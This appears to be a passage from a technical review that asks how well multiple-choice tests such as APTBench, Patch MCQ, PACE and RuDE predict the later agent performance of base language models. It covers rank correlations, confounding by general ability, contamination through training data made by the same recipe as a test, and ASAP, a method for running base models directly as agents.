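Qin and colleagues compared base models' APTBench scores with their trained versions' results on SWE-bench Verified. They found a strong positive correlation for both the software questions and the web-research questions. They used software results for the research questions too because web research had no widely accepted agent benchmark. General tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs were much weaker predictors. For example, six models with nearly equal MMLU scores differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. But the two comparisons used different sets of models, because several models in the general comparison, such as Qwen3-235B, have no public base version to run on APTBench.

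The correlation became stronger when Qin and colleagues removed the tasks with very long prompts. In the software half, these tasks were choosing the next plan and writing the next command while fixing an issue. In the research half, they were choosing the best report and matching a report's statements to a source. Qin and colleagues suggest that some models handle long inputs poorly, which lowers their scores for reasons unrelated to the task.

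GLM-4.5 scored 0% on writing the next command in issue fixing, where even the tiny Qwen3-1.7B scored 17.8%. A zero on 241 questions looks more like a technical failure than a lack of ability. It helped pull GLM-4.5's software average down to 40.3%, below the 41.6% of the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without the two long tasks, GLM-4.5 leads 48.1% to 41.6%. With so few models, one such result can noticeably change a correlation. However, dropping tasks after seeing the scores can also make a test look better than it is, so the shortened version needs checking on new models.

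### A second set of models

Yu and colleagues tested ten base models on APTBench, most of them newer than the benchmark. The trained versions of these models solve between 38.8% and 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation with those results was 0.879 for APTBench's software average and 0.903 for its research average. It was −0.394 for HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, and 0.830 for RepoBench, the best of the ordinary coding tests. APTBench's claim to predict better than general tests therefore held up, at least for its averages.

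The individual question types vary much more.

| What the solver chooses | Wrong options | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Next research step, Chinese | Corrupted versions of the correct step | 0.855 |
| Next research step, English | Corrupted versions of the correct step | 0.842 |
| Repair for a bug | Models' failed repairs | 0.830 |
| Setup plan | Corrupted versions of the correct plan | 0.818 |
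| Next plan in a repair | The agent's later plans | 0.806 |
| Solution to a setup error | Corrupted versions of the correct solution | 0.770 |
| Research report, English | Degraded reports | 0.650 |
| Research report, Chinese | Degraded reports | 0.515 |
| Research outline | Outlines altered by fixed rules | 0.491 |
| Location of a bug | Other code from the same file | 0.377 |
| Test that reproduces a bug | Models' failed tests | 0.316 |

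Tests with corrupted options appear near the top and in the middle of the table, and tests that use models' failed attempts appear near the top and at the bottom. The method of producing wrong options therefore doesn't explain the differences. Difficulty explains some of them. On the questions about reproducing a bug, all fourteen models in the original APTBench study scored between 21% and 29%, which is too narrow a range to rank them reliably.

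### Choosing, recognizing and continuing

Yu and colleagues also correlated three of their own measures with later performance, all taken at the decisive step of a repair. The first is Patch MCQ, the second is the probability the model assigns to the recorded edit, and the third is continuation from the history, which counts as a success if any of several attempts passes the software tests.

The best figures for the three are 0.903, 0.964 and 0.988, but they come from different trajectories. The first and third use trajectories from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose results they are supposed to predict, while the second uses trajectories from DeepSWE, a separate coding benchmark. The full results are closer together.

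| Measure | DeepSWE trajectories | SWE-bench Verified trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Patch MCQ | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| Probability of the recorded edit | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| Continuation, 8 attempts | 0.915 | 0.988 |
| Continuation, 16 attempts | 0.952 | 0.988 |
| Continuation, 32 attempts | 0.951 | 0.906 |

Patch MCQ has the lowest figure in each column, though not by a margin that ten models can establish. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation for ten models without ties is

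$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{10(10^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{165}.$$

Swapping two neighboring models adds 2 to the sum of squared rank differences and lowers the correlation by 0.012, so at 0.988 the two rankings differ by one swap. Some neighbors are practically tied. The trained versions of Kimi K2 and Nemotron Ultra scored 71.3% and 70.7% on 500 tasks, each with a standard error of about 2 points. Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and treat the figures as indicative. A rough 95% interval around 0.90 would run from about 0.6 to 0.98, and even that assumes the ten models are independent, although three are Nemotrons and two are DeepSeeks.

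The correlation also depends on how the tester reads the answers. On the same DeepSWE questions, it was 0.665 when Yu and colleagues scored each Patch MCQ option separately, 0.806 when they showed all the options together and read the models' probabilities for the option letters, and 0.867 when the models could reason first.

Patch MCQ and APTBench predict agent performance about equally well, even though Patch MCQ's options are checked by running software tests and an audit found 43% of the APTBench questions it examined invalid. Patch MCQ's 0.903 matches APTBench's research average, and its 0.867 is slightly below APTBench's software average. Better labels make it clearer what a right answer means, but they didn't produce a better ranking here.

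### Which performance, and after which training

Agent benchmarks sometimes rank the same models differently. Among the ten trained models, Kimi K2 ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks. Patch MCQ built from DeepSWE had a rank correlation of 0.927 with SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, but 0.796 with Terminal-Bench.

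Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EvalResearchBench*, had AI agents design inexpensive tests to predict how 13 models would rank on 14 established benchmarks. Because the benchmarks disagree with each other, even the best possible test could match their ordering of only about 91% of model pairs. The best agent-designed test matched about 75%. A simple sample of 120 public tasks matched 68%, but it did better than every agent-designed test on the coding benchmarks.

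Later performance also depends on the training each company gives its model. To reduce this effect, Yu and colleagues gave three base models the same training. The models scored 33.4%, 34.4% and 36.2% on Patch MCQ before the training, and they ranked in the same order after it, when they solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified. But two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and the two lowest-scoring models were only one point apart on Patch MCQ and almost 25 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. Agreement was weaker for some measures when the trajectories came from other benchmarks.

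### Why a test with faulty questions can still predict

Faulty questions do not harm a ranking if every model gets the same score on them. If a share $v$ of the questions is valid and every model scores $c$ on the rest, a model that scores $a$ on the valid questions scores $va + (1-v)c$ overall. This moves the models' scores closer together but keeps their order, so the correlation with agent performance stays the same apart from extra noise.

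This can't explain the scores on the setup-error questions, though. The few that the audit found valid could account for at most 9.5 points of difference between any two models, yet Kimi K2 scored almost 69 points higher than Qwen3-1.7B. Stronger models must therefore have chosen the marked answer far more often on the invalid questions too, so those questions also help rank the models.

A common cause can produce a high correlation without any skill specific to agents. Let $X$ be the test score, $Y$ the later agent performance and $G$ general ability. If $X$ and $Y$ depend linearly on $G$ and have nothing else in common,

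$$\text{corr}(X,Y) = \text{corr}(X,G) \times \text{corr}(Y,G).$$

If general ability has a correlation of 0.95 with both test scores and agent performance, the two will have a correlation of 0.90 with each other. Stronger models may be better at spotting a giveaway in the options, so a test that measured only this skill could still predict performance well.

In APTBench, the part with the highest rank correlation, 0.988, has the model read a complete Chinese web-research trajectory and write the final answer. The test scores that answer by how many words it shares with the reference. The task involves no wrong options and no code, yet it ranked the ten models for software repair as well as any other measure.

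General ability isn't the whole explanation, because HumanEval should then have predicted well too. HumanEval may have predicted poorly partly because such tests have become so easy that they no longer separate the models well. On MBPP, a similar test, the ten models' scores range only from 67.2% to 86.0%. Another possible common cause is agent data in pretraining. Qin and colleagues think such data explains why Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher, in relative terms, than the similar-sized SmolLM3-3B on their software questions. But that data could teach a model both what an agent's next step typically looks like and how to choose one.

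### Prediction from unrelated questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts agent performance from questions that involve no agent. It starts with nearly 60,000 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, it selects the 100 questions on which models' results best track their agent scores, then fits a regression. To test the method, the paper leaves out each of 14 models in turn, repeats the selection without that model and predicts its score.

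The average error was 3.8 percentage points and the average rank correlation was 0.81. For SWE-bench Verified, the rank correlation was only 0.67, and it fell to 0.39 when Song and colleagues left out a resampling step meant to reduce noise. Even so, the method ordered 79% of model pairs correctly, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agents.

The questions it selected are more revealing than its accuracy. SWE-bench Verified is entirely text, yet 65 of the 100 questions selected to predict it test the understanding of images, such as visual puzzles and pictures of web pages. Only 7 test writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the direct coding questions, while the visual ones separated the strongest models. Nobody would conclude from this that agents repair software by solving visual puzzles. **By the same reasoning, a correlation between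 APTBench and agent performance can't establish that the questions measure reasoning about a history.**

APTBench's research questions combine early stops, needless searches and malformed calls in one score, so the 0.842 correlation for English steps could come mainly from rejecting any one of them. A test-maker would have better evidence after measuring how often each model rejects each type of error and correlating each rate with agent performance. If rejecting malformed calls predicted performance as well as rejecting early stops did, there would be little reason to credit the correlation to following the history.

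It would also help to check whether the models' options-only scores, obtained without the task or history, correlate with later performance. If they predict it as well as the ordinary scores do, the ordinary scores' correlation with performance is no evidence that the history matters. Separating these effects from general ability would take many more than ten models.

### Degraded answers outside tool use

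*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to degrading a tool call. Its test, RuDE, has base models choose between two long written answers on subjects such as medicine, law or creative writing. Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer that meets every item on a list of criteria, then writes a version of about the same length that breaks one to five of them. GPT-4.1 checks that this version fails the chosen criteria and still meets all the others, and sends it back for another attempt if not. Checking that the other criteria still hold would be useful for tool calls too, because it catches accidental extra errors.

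The base models' RuDE scores correlated with their trained versions' results at above 0.90. However, the trained models were evaluated on the same benchmarks that had supplied RuDE's tasks and criteria, so this is a narrower prediction than using multiple-choice scores to predict how an agent performs. Li, Ma and colleagues also trained three models with reinforcement learning on the medical tasks, and the models ranked in the order their RuDE scores had predicted.

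The questions were much harder when the worse answer had fewer faults. On complex instructions, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose correctly 93.1% of the time when the worse answer broke five criteria and 70.1% when it broke one. Tool-call questions could vary in difficulty in a similar way, although a short call has less room for several independent errors.

Seven of the sixteen models scored below the 50% chance level on the legal and financial questions, even when the worse answer broke five criteria. Gemma3-4B scored 37.9% on 4,542 pairs, which is too far below 50% to be the result of guessing. Unusable replies might explain these low scores. If so, the scores partly measure whether a base model can answer in the required form, and that ability could also contribute to the correlation.

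### Checking tests of reward models

Best-of-$n$ selection is a more direct practical test of a reward model's score. An agent proposes $n$ actions or whole attempts, and the reward model picks one. Li and colleagues include a meta-evaluation among their analyses of ToolPRMBench. For a benchmark like this, it is important to know whether agents succeed more often when guided by the reward models that score higher on it.

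A reward model's accuracy on pairs doesn't determine how often it will pick the right action from a larger set. Suppose one of eight proposals is right, and the model ranks it above any particular wrong one 80% of the time. If the seven comparisons were independent, the right proposal would win all of them only $0.8^7 \approx 21\%$ of the time. If the model instead gave each proposal a score, and the scores for right and wrong actions followed bell curves of equal width, the right proposal would score highest about 45% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. Real proposals complicate this, since all eight may contain the same mistake, or several may be right.

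### When training data follow the test's recipe

The correlations come from companies' finished models, but Qin and colleagues intended APTBench to guide training while it is under way. They also suggest using the same method to produce pretraining data on a large scale. A team that did both would be training its model on data made the same way as the test it uses to measure progress.

*Youtu-LLM*, a small model from Tencent, was trained and tested in much the same areas. Tencent's Youtu Lab co-developed APTBench, and the Youtu-LLM team extended the benchmark with questions on mathematics and tool use. The team also pretrained the model on 200 billion tokens of agent trajectories, including 70 billion of coding, 60 billion of web research, 20 billion of mathematics, and 25 billion of tool use, planning and similar work.

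It is fine to train a model on the skills a test is meant to measure. But if the training data also shares incidental features with the test, the model's score can rise even if it gets no better at acting. If the same kind of agent wrote the training trajectories and the correct options, the model may come to prefer the correct options because they sound familiar. If a team also generates practice questions with the test's degradation prompt, the model can learn how that prompt's distractors are usually worded.

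Removing copies of test questions from the training data doesn't solve this. The Youtu-LLM team searched its science and code data for benchmark text, but such a search can miss new questions made by the same recipe, which needn't share any text with the old ones. A past correlation between scores and agent performance doesn't help much either. If most of the models used to measure it had never trained on such questions, it can't show what happens when a team starts to optimize the score.

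Li and colleagues found some evidence of the problem when they trained reward models by supervised learning on two of the four sources in ToolPRMBench. The models improved on questions like those in their training data, but their performance on questions from other sources fell by 20.4% in relative terms. The drop was 13.6% for models that had also learned to write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved performance on both kinds of questions.

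A team can guard against misleading gains by keeping a second set of questions that it never uses for training decisions, with trajectories from a different agent and distractors from a different prompt. If the score rises only on the first set, the model has probably learned patterns in how that set's distractors were made. The team can also run the options-only control on successive versions of the model. A rising score there would show that the model is getting better at picking the answer from the options alone.

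### Running the base model after all

The most convincing check is to let the base model act. In October 2026, a group that included several of APTBench's developers published a way to do this, called ASAP. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, argue that a score on fixed questions can't show whether a model explores, makes useful edits, tests them and recovers from failure. Their method treats the agent's work as a text for the model to continue:

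1. The model receives the task and the first three steps of a trained model's trajectory, as plain text with no chat formatting.
2. It continues the text with its thinking and one action. Simple tags mark where the action begins and ends.
3. The software runs the action and adds the result to the text. The model then continues, for up to 30 steps.
4. If the model submits its work without having edited anything, or keeps repeating an action, it gets one short hint. If it does the same thing again, the run ends.

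Six base models attempted SWE-bench Verified eight times each. Their average success rates ranged from 7.1% to 37.7% with the SWE-agent harness and from 4.0% to 39.2% with the OpenHands harness. In an earlier test, Yu and colleagues ran base models as agents, and only Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved any tasks, with a success rate of 20.2%. The same model solved 34.2% with ASAP and SWE-agent.

Much of the difficulty came from the format. In a trial on 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 4.3% when the whole interaction had to be in JSON, a strict data format, and 33.0% in the format Qin, Huang and colleagues chose. It still solved 24% without the three opening steps. The researchers stopped at three because longer openings began to reveal parts of the solution. Base models can therefore act as agents better than earlier attempts suggested, which weakens one of the main reasons for testing them by multiple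 choice.

Two of these models, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, were also in the original APTBench study. GLM-4.5 did better as an agent with both harnesses, solving 16.0% of tasks with SWE-agent compared with 7.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also scored higher on APTBench's software questions when the long tasks were excluded, but lower on the full set, where the zero reduced its score. One pair of models is too few to test APTBench, but this case shows how a technical failure in a proxy could lead a company to choose the wrong model.

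Running the models also showed that they tended to fail in different ways, which a single score would hide. On 100 tasks, 63.3% of MiMo-V2.5's non-empty repairs were correct, compared with 43.6% of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's. But MiMo-V2.5 ended a third of its runs without producing a repair, often after repetitive exploration, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did so in a quarter.

Qin, Huang and colleagues then tracked their own model through five stages of pretraining, and the results bear directly on the choice of error types. In the second stage, which added question-answering and instruction data, the share of tool calls that were valid rose from 79.8% to 97.1%, but the model still solved only 10.2% of the tasks. In the third stage, which introduced agent trajectories and longer inputs, it solved 27.3%. It also edited code and ran tests much more often.

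Scores on a test whose distractors were mostly malformed calls would probably have risen most in the second stage, before most of the improvement in solving tasks. Scores on a test with distractors that depend on the history might have tracked progress in the third stage better, though nobody has run that comparison.

ASAP has been checked against later performance on only four base models. They kept the same order after identical additional training, which would happen by chance one time in 24, and two of them were almost tied. Qin, Huang and colleagues treat this as a check of consistency, and don't claim that ASAP fully predicts how trained models will perform. ASAP also takes far more computation than multiple choice, with 4,000 agent runs for each version of a model on SWE-bench Verified. A team could use multiple-choice questions for frequent checks during training and run ASAP occasionally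 to see whether a rising multiple-choice score still means the model solves more tasks.
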